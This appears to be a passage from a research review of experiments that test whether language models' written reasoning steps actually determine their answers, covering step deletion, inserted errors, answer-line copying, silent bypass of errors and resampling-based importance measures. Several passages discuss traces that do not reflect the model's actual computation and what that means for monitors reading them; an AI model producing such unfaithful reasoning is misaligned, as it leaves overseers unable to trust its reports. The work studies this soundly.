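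The outside judge helps a little with the missing baseline. On GSM8K, it typically needed about two thirds of a Qwen3 trace, whereas Qwen3 needed only the first step. On 48 Qwen3 traces from MATH-500, the shortest sufficient opening was never the same for the judge and Qwen3, and Qwen3 needed less in 96% of them. The openings that were enough for Qwen3 therefore seldom stated the answer in a form that another capable reader could use. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style. It may also have been solving the problem from the question. However, DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest of the four models, shows a much smaller gap than Qwen3, which counts against this second explanation. Testing both the judge and Qwen3 with an empty trace would help to separate the two explanations.

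A high score from the judge is better evidence that the partial trace already contains the solution, though the judge was also given the problem and may have solved some of it without the trace. If both readers can answer from the first 40% of a trace, the rest probably adds little *information*. Zhai and colleagues say that ρ measures only this informational redundancy, but elsewhere they describe the long tails of QwQ and Qwen3 traces as "simply idle".

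Zhai and colleagues' theoretical argument has a related weakness. They consider a problem that requires K successful moves, where each attempt succeeds with probability p and training rewards a right answer regardless of length. From this they derive that no policy with a finite average length can be optimal. But a model could keep trying until its Kth success and then stop. With K = 2 and p = 1/2, it needs four attempts on average and always succeeds. The proof excludes this policy by treating the number of attempts as independent of their outcomes. The result does hold for a model that cannot tell whether an attempt has worked, but that model's later attempts are useful because each makes a right answer more likely. The theory also counts verification as idle only because they assume its contribution is zero.

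### Deleting one step from a finished trace

A simpler explanation for the low share of critical steps is that deleting one step from the middle of a trace leaves the ending, and the answer in it, in place. Zhai and colleagues also gave the judge only the end of each trace. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% was enough for a correct answer in all 120 traces from MATH-500, and for DeepSeek-R1 the last steps were enough at least 96% of the time.

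Zhai and colleagues describe leave-one-out deletion as an upper bound on the share of indispensable steps. For the share of steps that contributed to the original run, it is closer to a lower bound, because the answer can stay the same after a step is deleted if later text already includes what that step contributed. It would be an upper bound only if the edits themselves disrupted the model and changed its answer for reasons unrelated to the step.

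Percentages also make critical steps look rarer than they are. If the Qwen3 traces in the GSM8K deletion test were of average length, 8.9% is about one and a half critical steps per trace. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, 8.3% is nearly two. A trace can depend on two particular steps even when most of its steps are individually dispensable. The model may not be able to do without all the dispensable steps at once, which is why some researchers search for the smallest set of steps that suffices.

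Repeated results can protect an answer against the deletion of one step, but they don't show that the reasoning has finished. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate value before it makes the last calculation. In the theatre trace, such a rule might stop at a repeated 168.

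### When the answer line does the work

An explicit final answer makes earlier steps look unnecessary when they are deleted. It can also make late steps look more important than they are. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed this using the solutions supplied with GSM8K problems, which end in a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds, corrupted one third by swapping operators and changing numbers, then gave a model the whole text and asked only for the answer.

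With Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model not trained for long reasoning, corrupting the first or middle third had no measurable effect, while corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%. Garcia then replaced the answer line with a neutral-sounding phrase, left the other steps unchanged and repeated the test on 300 problems. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, and the middle third became the most sensitive, with a drop of about 6 points. Most of the original drop therefore seems to have come from corrupting the answer line rather than the other final steps.

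In a second experiment Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia takes this to mean that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. For these models it does, but how much the reasoning matters depends on whether the answer line is correct. Corrupting the reasoning lowers the score by 5 points when the answer line is right and by 38 when it is wrong. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with drops of 1 and 31 points. A researcher who corrupts intermediate steps but leaves the correct answer at the bottom sees only the small effect, even though the model can use those steps and does so when the answer line is wrong.

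Garcia separately tested the upper-right cell of that table, correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, on more models. Qwen 2.5-3B gave that wrong answer 63% of the time, and three 7-billion-parameter models did so 98 to 100% of the time. These models needed the supplied text, since they solved at most 6% of the problems from the question alone. They could also use the steps, since Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of a set of 200 problems when given the steps without an answer line. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came last, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question.

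The effect also occurs when the model wrote the solution itself: Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time when the reasoning above it was its own. Yet it could rarely answer correctly without that reasoning. When Garcia stopped it partway and asked for an answer, accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after the first, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% with the full trace. The redundancy study lacks such measurements starting from zero steps. Garcia's results show that the model builds up its answer step by step, but makes little use of those steps when it reads a finished text with an answer at the end.

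The finding depends on model size. Qwen3-14B followed 48% of wrong answers, Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters) followed 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed 1%. At 32 billion parameters, corrupting any part of a solution without an answer line had almost no effect. Garcia did not test frontier models, and restricts the main claims to open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and to text that ends in an explicit answer line.

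Removing the answer line also introduced errors. One replacement phrase led Qwen 2.5-7B to flip the sign of its answer in 94 of 100 cases. With a blander phrase, its accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it. This supports the main result, but the subset was chosen after the fact.

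The added-mistake test of Lanham and colleagues avoids the flaw, although Garcia presents part of the work as a re-run of their protocol. After adding a mistake, they discarded the rest of the trace and had the model write a new ending, so no old answer line remained to copy. They noticed the same danger in their paraphrasing test and reworded only the opening, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Their early-answering test is more exposed to the problem. On AQuA, the model seldom gave its original answer from a shortened trace until the last two sentences were included, which may partly reflect where it wrote the answer down.

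Garcia recommends that every corruption study measure accuracy from the question alone, report where the answer appears in the text, and test early, middle and late steps separately. Measuring accuracy from the question alone would have settled much of the uncertainty about one-step openings. Researchers would have to measure it for each model, since on GSM8K it was 6% for Qwen 2.5-3B and 30% for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family.

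### What models do when nobody edits the trace

How much a deletion test misses depends on how often models repeat and redo their work unprompted. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, which attempted 60 problems 100 times each. The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest. The same model, with its thinking mode off, scored every line of each trace for backtracking on a scale up to 100. Redone derivations also counted as backtracking.

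At a threshold of 50, which leaves out most routine checking, about 80% of the correct traces from the 2024 contest and 99% of the wrong ones contained at least one backtrack. The first backtrack came after about 2,500 words in correct traces, which had a median length of about 5,750 words, and after about 3,500 words in wrong traces, which had a median length of almost 15,000.

Backtracking also continued to the end of wrong traces. In the last twentieth of the trace, about 10% of lines passed the threshold in wrong traces, compared with under 2% in correct ones. Backtracks tended to cluster, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted bursts, in which each backtrack starts within 500 words of the previous one. Correct traces averaged 1.2 bursts and wrong traces 4.0. The differences were in the same direction for the 2025 contest, two other models and two other question sets, though the gap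 was small on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with shorter traces.

Correct traces matter most for ablation studies because researchers usually test those. If most of them contain at least one firm reconsideration, deleting an early step will often leave a later passage that covers the same reasoning. Backtracking can also hide the value of a step that the model abandoned. A failed approach may have led the model to the one that worked, but once the trace contains the successful approach, deleting the failed one has no effect.

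These counts are limited because the scores aren't backed by human labels and a retraction doesn't always come with a second derivation of the same result. *First Try Matters* (2025) gives more direct evidence of repetition by examining what eight reasoning models write after they first state a candidate answer. This text made up 16.8 to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5%. On easier datasets such as MATH-500, the models stated their first candidate earlier and did more checking afterwards. Copies of the answer that survive deletion are therefore likely to be most common on the kind of problem that deletion studies often use.

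Much of this checking may not be independent. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeat their earlier reasoning when they verify an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers during verification, and all five corrections were changes of format. Such a check is weak evidence that the answer is right, because it will usually repeat the original mistakes, but it still adds another copy of the result to the trace.

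## Inserting errors and letting the model continue

If deleting a step doesn't change the answer, the model may have copied that step's result from later in the trace. A researcher can rule this out by corrupting a step, discarding everything after it and having the model write the rest. Lanham and colleagues used this design in their added-mistakes test, but they recorded only whether the final answer changed. Later studies also examine what the model writes between the error and the answer.

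### Followed, corrected or bypassed

Once the theatre trace gives 158 seats instead of 168, the model may follow the error and answer 120, correct the error explicitly, or answer 130 without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu call this last outcome *silent bypass*, whether or not the model writes out the multiplication again.

They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model with 9 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, on questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept the 7,691 questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps, and corrupted a single step that came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the answer. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right or a denial of a fact.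 This gave 21,238 continuations. They then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy without edits | Bypassed | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
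| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed more errors on question sets they found harder. The same trend appears within MMLU, where the format and corruption types are constant. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts", although the second figure is based on only 54 continuations. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and becomes "load-bearing" on hard ones.

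The distilled model followed far fewer errors. Jia and Mu think that reinforcement learning gave it a habit of checking its work. However, they corrupted only the numbered steps that it writes after its thinking trace. If the trace stayed in the model's context, as it normally would, the model could copy the correct working from it. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles an error inside its reasoning.

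### How far to trust the labels

A keyword rule and then a language model, Claude Haiku, sorted the continuations into the three classes. Jia and Mu used four versions of the judge's instructions to rejudge the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error. The share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version.

The versions give different labels to some cases, such as when the corrupted step claims that "not(True)" is true and the model then computes with the correct value without comment. The instructions behind the table above count this as a correction because the model overrode the claim. Stricter instructions require some sign in the text that the model detected the error. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations, agreed on 97.4% of them, and mostly took the stricter view. Of 119 continuations originally labelled as corrected, they labelled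 86 as bypass. Their labels were closest to those from the version that gave 89.2%. The table therefore overstates explicit correction, and most of Gemma's recoveries probably included no written sign that it had detected the error.

The rate of followed errors had to stay the same under all four versions because the judge saw only continuations outside that class. The human labels are a better test. The two annotators always agreed on whether a continuation belonged in the class, but they found that the software had misread some answers. Of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations it had marked as followed, 14 gave the right answer. The software had usually picked up a stray letter "A" instead. In a small random sample, the rate on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 11 in 25 to 6 in 25 after correction. That is still higher than on MMLU (4 in 27) or GSM8K (0 in 8), so the trend remains, but 40.9% is probably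 too high.

A wrong answer also doesn't always mean the model reasoned from the error. When Jia and Mu inserted sentences asserting a wrong final number into Llama's GSM8K solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty because the model treated the assertion as its answer and stopped. Jia and Mu left this test out of their main results.

For the main test, they measured what share of the tokens found only in the corrupted version of a step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 0.38 when Gemma followed the error and 0.27 when it bypassed it. The difference suggests that Gemma does use the false content when it follows an error. The 0.27 suggests that it also used the false content in some continuations that bypassed the error, although numbers can recur by chance.

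Jia and Mu also tried to read the outcome from Gemma's activations, the values its layers compute as it processes the text. They trained *probes*, small classifiers, on activations around the corrupted step. The best probe for bypass was right 79.4% of the time, about 12 points better than always guessing the most common class, and the best probe for followed errors was right 86.2% of the time. Accuracy again depended on the labels. A three-way probe scored 99.9% on labels from the keyword rule but only 75.0% on the judge's labels, because the rule's labels partly reflected which type of corruption Jia and Mu had used. Against human labels from an earlier pilot, the bypass probe scored 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always answering "bypass".

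They then tested whether adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote could change the outcome. Over 11,556 generations, adding a single direction had no reliable effect at any strength or layer, and random directions did just as well. Adding eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error, but almost never in cases where it had bypassed the error. The probes therefore detect something correlated with the outcome, but there is little evidence that it controls the outcome.

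### Difficulty and the type of error

GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical errors, so either difficulty or error type could explain the rise in followed errors. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations of task and error type. Gemma followed 6.5% of misleading text on GSM8K, close to the 3.9% for numerical errors. On multistep arithmetic, a task within BIG-Bench Hard, it followed 64.5% of numerical errors but only 18.6% of misleading text.

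Jia and Mu fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. But the type of error changed the rate on multistep arithmetic by 46 points. The regression could hardly detect this because its highest level of difficulty consisted only of multistep arithmetic with numerical errors, so any effect of error type at that level counted as an effect of difficulty. The comparison within MMLU is better evidence that difficulty matters. On tasks about logic or counting, numerical errors did no more damage than text, and Jia and Mu suggest that these errors did not affect anything the model needed there.

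### What a recovered answer shows

Jia and Mu infer that if the model recovers the right answer, the written chain did not causally determine the output. This inference is too strong even for the edited run. When the model writes "Wait, 158 is wrong, it should be 168" and subtracts from 168, its answer may depend entirely on the written correction. Recovery shows that the answer did not follow from the corrupted step, but the rest of the chain may still have determined it.

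For the original run, a little algebra shows how much the data leave open. Let u be the share of runs in which the model takes a correct value from the written step. Let c be the share of those runs in which it would override the value if the value were false. If following an error always produces a wrong answer, the share of followed errors is

f = u(1 − c)

On GSM8K, f is 0.039. Gemma may have used the written step in only 3.9% of runs and never overridden an error, or it may have used the step in every run and overridden 96.1% of the errors. Jia and Mu attribute the rise in f on harder questions to a rise in u, the rate at which the model uses the step. But errors are harder to spot on harder questions, so c, the rate at which it overrides them, may have fallen instead. Their design cannot separate the two explanations. They accept that a trace can reflect the model's actual computation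 even when the bypass rate is high, but they also argue that the trace gives a monitor no information on easy tasks, which would follow only if u were low.

The formula makes f a lower bound on u only if a model that follows the false version of a step would also have used the true one. This assumption is reasonable for a changed number but doubtful for an inserted sentence such as "The answer is clearly B", because a model may follow a stated conclusion even if it would not have used the step that the sentence replaced.

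An older study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), shows how much c can vary. Yee, Li and colleagues changed numbers in correct solutions to maths word problems, cut the solutions after the change and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would change the answer if the model followed it. With a March 2023 version of GPT-4, they compared errors in different places.

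| Type of error | Evidence left in the text | Right answers, range over four problem sets | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: the model misquotes a number given earlier | The right number still appears above | 95–99% | 95% |
| Calculation: a newly derived result is wrong | The inputs to the calculation | 74–79% | 79% |
| Propagated: the wrong result appears twice | The inputs, against two copies of the wrong result | 26–54% | 26% |

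On GSM8K, GPT-4 thus gave wrong answers after 5% of copying errors and 74% of propagated errors. By Jia and Mu's reasoning, GPT-4 would hardly be using its written chain in the first case and would depend on it in the second, even though the model and problem set are the same. The three conditions alter different numbers, so u may also differ somewhat. Still, the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 could look up the right number after a copying error, but after a propagated error it had seen the wrong number twice and had reason to trust it.

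In another test, Yee and colleagues replaced ten random letters in the text before a calculation error. The misspellings contain no information about the arithmetic, but Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%. Yee and colleagues suggest that signs of carelessness lead a model to expect mistakes. Whatever the reason, the arithmetic error was of the same kind in both conditions, so the increase is better evidence of how readily the model overrides a number than of whether it normally uses one.

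### Which errors models recover from

The size of an error can also matter. Yee and colleagues compared errors that added 1 to a number with errors that added 101. On GSM8K, the larger errors raised recovery from 79% to 98% for GPT-4, from 68% to 90% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 32% to 79% for Llama 3 70B. Jia and Mu, however, found almost no difference between adding 1 to a number and doubling it, perhaps because a doubled number rarely looks absurd.

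Models that recover at similar rates may do so in different ways. After ordinary calculation errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered 79% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 70%. Annotators found some written basis for the correct value in about two thirds of GPT-4's recoveries, but in fewer than one in twenty of Claude's. Yee and colleagues call these recoveries faithful even when the model recalculates without mentioning the error, so GPT-4's figure is not a count of explicit corrections.

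In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to show that models can repair errors without any training in long reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, then continued after a separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserted an error. QwQ and R1 are the only reasoning models in the table.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, after error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, after error |
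|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The two large standard models recovered on more than 40% of GSM8K problems. Some of their corrections read like those of a reasoning model. When the inserted error gave a discount as 50% instead of 30%, Qwen 2.5 calculated a wrong price, wrote that the problem gives 30%, and recalculated. In other cases, the models recovered without mentioning the error. In one of Gemma's solutions, the corrupted text subtracted 498 pounds from 125 instead of adding them, and Gemma continued with "= 623 pounds", the correct sum.

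Gemma's low score on GSM8K conflicts with Jia and Mu's results. Their Gemma, with a third as many parameters, reached the right answer after 96% of errors on the same problem set, compared with 12% in Silver and colleagues' study. Differences in how the two studies made their errors probably explain part of the gap. Silver and colleagues told the corrupting model to make a change that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and in their sample corruption the results are updated to match. In Jia and Mu's study, almost four fifths of the GSM8K errors were swapped operators. If the result after the equals sign stayed the same, the corrupted step still contained the right number. Jia and Mu also don't report checking that each error would have changed the answer. But even when they changed a number, Gemma followed only 8.6% of errors, so much of the gap remains unexplained.

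The two studies also report different effects of problem difficulty. After an inserted error, all seven models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on the harder MATH-500 than on GSM8K. Gemma 2 27B, for example, kept 44% on MATH-500 and 13% on GSM8K. Silver and colleagues note this without explaining it. An error in the first 100 tokens may matter less in a long competition solution than in a short word problem. Models therefore don't consistently follow more errors on harder problems across experimental designs.

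QwQ recovered on 66% of GSM8K problems when the corrupted opening was its own, but on only 24% when another model had written it. R1 recovered almost equally often in both cases. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts checking its work only when the text so far resembles its usual style.

### Reasoning models and expressions of doubt

In a much larger test of reasoning models, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used nine open models and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all of them could solve. They cut each model's own trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven edits and sampled eight continuations:

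- They added a correct step written by another model, or had another model paraphrase the whole trace so far.
- They filled the last step with random characters, or replaced it with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, or replaced the last step with the opening of an unrelated piece of reasoning.

A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were right. Most models scored close to perfect on most edits. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early edits did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

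Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ was robust on 97% of problems when it continued edited traces from the smallest model, while the smallest model was robust on only 67% when it continued QwQ's.

These scores are high partly because of the design. All the models could solve these problems, and the added wrong step came after correct work that stayed in the trace, so a model could recover just by ignoring one paragraph. The result shows that added errors seldom stop these models from recovering, but not how much the models needed the steps before the error.

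In worked examples, the models often wrote "Wait" just after an edit. Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to detect doubt in the 20 sentences after each edit. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, however, lowered the rate to about 8% in the sentences that followed, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The paraphrased text itself also contained few doubtful sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery.

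The evidence for this is mixed. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that ended correctly. Paraphrasing changes the style of everything the model has written, so the loss of doubtful phrases is only one possible reason for the drop in accuracy. A more direct test added "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. With edits at the 10% point, this raised robustness by 20.5 points after unrelated reasoning, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step and 1.1 after an invented fact. Most models already recovered from those two edits so often that there was little room to improve. The word clearly helps a model return to the problem after a change of subject, but its role in repairing wrong steps is less certain.

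### When the beginning is wrong

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the ability of reasoning models to correct themselves has been overestimated. One of their models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is also in the study by von Recum and colleagues. Liao, Chen and colleagues define the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", which can run to thousands of tokens. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and forced an answer after the first step. When that answer was wrong, final-answer accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop remained when they grouped problems by difficulty, but it is still a correlation, since whatever caused the error in the first step could also have caused errors later in the trace.

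They then took the model's own final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They put this text at the start of a new trace, added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8% of the time after the unaltered working and 28.5% of the time after the altered working. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

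Liao and colleagues call this a minor perturbation, but the altered number is the final answer, at the end of what looks like a complete solution. As in Garcia's tests with a wrong answer line, the model may use a stated result without redoing the work. The comparison also exaggerates the harm. The 94.8% accuracy with unaltered working is far above what the model would normally score on AIME, because the model is given a full solution. Part of the fall comes from losing that help, so accuracy from the question alone would be the right baseline for self-correction.

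Their benchmark, LaBoR, uses that baseline. It has 53 competition problems, each with a wrong first step written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Starting from the wrong step lowered most models' accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points compared with the question alone, or about two to six problems. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model at 47.2%, lost nothing. These drops are much smaller than in the first experiment, even though Liao and colleagues kept only wrong steps from which two smaller models failed to recover. The drops are not trivial, though, because even the best model solved fewer than half the problems from the question alone.

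Other studies also find early errors more damaging. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors inserted a quarter of the way through, 27.4% of those halfway and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through. This is partly because an early error has more steps after it that can build on it and fewer correct steps before it. In LaBoR the model has no correct work of its own to return to, whereas a late error in von Recum and colleagues' tests follows most of a correct solution.

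### Extra length as a sign of damage

Even when the final answer stays the same, correcting the error may make the trace longer. In the theatre trace, a model that writes 120, identifies the total as wrong and starts again produces several extra sentences. Counting them could reveal an effect that the final answers alone don't show.

von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each edited trace with the original, leaving out the inserted text. The table shows the average change for four of their models.

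| Edit | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-32B | R1-Distill-7B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +8% | +5% | 0% | +404% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +14% | +9% | +390% |
| Invented fact | +18% | +20% | +15% | +392% |
| Random characters | +6% | +10% | +34% | +502% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +167% | +159% | +124% | +625% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −44% | −35% | −60% | +331% |

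Inserting a correct step is the natural control for inserting a wrong one. Phi-4's traces became about five times as long even after a correct step, so its figures alone don't show how much an error lengthens a trace. For the other three models, a wrong step lengthened traces by 8 or 9 percentage points more than a correct one did. This effect was modest but consistent, and the errors rarely changed the answer.

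The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace far more than a wrong step did, although it contained no claim about the problem. It replaced the last step, but losing that step can't explain the added length, because filling the step with random characters lengthened QwQ's trace by only 6%. The model presumably spent the extra text working out why the paragraph was there. A much longer trace therefore shows that the edit disturbed the model, but a strange edit could do that even if the model didn't need the step it replaced.

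Length also depends on whether the model recovers at all. When Liao and colleagues changed the answer to a false number, traces became 18% longer for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 2% longer for Qwen3-8B. These averages include many traces in which the model accepted the false answer and made no repair. A useful measure would include only continuations that reach the right answer and compare each corrupted step with a correct replacement of similar length and style.

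Deleting the step and measuring how much extra text the model needs without it would come closer to measuring the step's value. If a researcher cuts the theatre trace before step 3, the model has to write the multiplication again, which adds about one sentence. But it may also rewrite "Okay, a question about a theatre" because it usually starts that way, which adds a similar amount. A step can also matter without adding any length, as when Gemma wrote "= 623 pounds" after the wrong operator and recovered without extra words.

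## Resampling the trace until the content stays away

When a researcher corrupts a reasoning step, the model may react to the error. Resampling avoids this because the researcher inserts nothing false. Instead, the researcher cuts the trace just before a chosen sentence and has the model continue from there many times, generating its own alternatives to the sentence and everything after it. Comparing these rollouts with others that start just after the sentence gives an estimate of how much the sentence changed the outcome. However, the model may write the removed content again, and the more elaborate resampling measures exist mainly to deal with this problem.

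### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues compared three measures on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Correct and incorrect answers are both common on such problems, so a single sentence could raise or lower the model's accuracy. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in all, and sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence.

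All three measures use the *KL divergence*, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and can never be negative.

*Forced-answer importance* is the older approach. The researcher stops the model just before sentence Sᵢ and again just after it, forces an answer each time, and computes the divergence between the two sets of answers.

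*Resampling importance* uses full rollouts instead. Let Aᵢ be the final answer when the model continues from just after Sᵢ, and A′ᵢ the final answer when it continues from just before, writing some sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ. Then

resampling importance = D[p(A′ᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

In some rollouts Tᵢ is just Sᵢ in other words. *Counterfactual importance* leaves those out:

counterfactual importance = D[p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

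The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". To decide this automatically, Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model, a small network that turns sentences into vectors and places similar sentences close together. They count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8.

The filter matters even more for KL divergence than for accuracy, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so regeneration shrinks it faster. In the earlier example, where the model restores the content nine times in ten, the measured drop in accuracy was a tenth of the true one. The measured divergence is 0.017 instead of 1.03, a sixtieth of the true value. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same position would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance, if the only outcomes are right and wrong. This arithmetic suggests that the unfiltered measure underestimates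 the importance of sentences that the model keeps reproducing, whereas Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate their importance.

### Sentence 13

In the trace about the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666, the model has settled on 20 bits by sentence 11. Sentence 12 is a plan to check this, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 is a plan to count the bits from the decimal value instead: "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal".

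In rollouts from successive sentences, accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers don't show this jump because the only bit count in the text at that point is still 20. The model finishes the decimal conversion at sentence 32 and reaches the correct count of 19 at sentence 41, so forced answers make these later calculations look responsible for the improvement.

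Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote when they resampled this position. Three led to a wrong answer. In one of these, the model began to think about "the conversion process". In another, it noted that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and the rollout went wrong even though the model had written out the leading zero. Of the two that led to the right answer, one proposed converting the number to decimal first. This rewords sentence 13, and the filter is meant to discard such rewordings.

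Sentence 13 made the right answer much more likely, but the model still had to resolve the disagreement between its two results. The model goes back to 20 bits at sentence 68, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. The rollouts settle at 100% accuracy only after sentence 73. The transcript therefore doesn't quite support Bogdan and Macar's statement, in their Alignment Forum summary of the work, that sentence 13 determines the content of all the sentences after it.

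### Why plans outscore calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had a language model label every sentence by its function. About a third of the sentences were calculations, the largest group, while 16% were planning and 14% expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking. Calculations ranked as the most important type under forced answering, but planning and uncertainty ranked highest under counterfactual importance. A repeat on R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the same ranking.

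The model's calculations are necessary but predetermined, as Bogdan and colleagues point out. Once a trace includes the plan to convert 66666 to decimal, the model will almost always go on to write that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216. Resampling assigns importance to the sentence where the trace could have gone another way, so a low score for a calculation doesn't mean the model could do without it.

The filter doesn't fix this, because it checks only the sentence in position i. Suppose a researcher resamples step 3 of the theatre trace, and the model writes "38 of the seats are broken". This differs in meaning from "14 rows of 12 seats make 168 seats", so the rollout passes the filter. In the next sentence the model multiplies 14 by 12. The analysis counts this as a run without step 3, although the model calculated the same total one sentence later. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary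 and say that it doesn't fully deal with overdetermined sentences or formally examine error correction.

They also measure the effect of one sentence on a later one, F:

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

F "appears" if some sentence in the rollout resembles it closely enough. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the filter in the second term, which would make the effects look smaller.) One example is an incorrect trace on a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. When the model writes that the difference is 187 − 98 = 89, a later self-check becomes 28 percentage points more likely. The next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference," makes the start of a full recheck 32 points more likely. None of the checks corrected the model's error, which was counting 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

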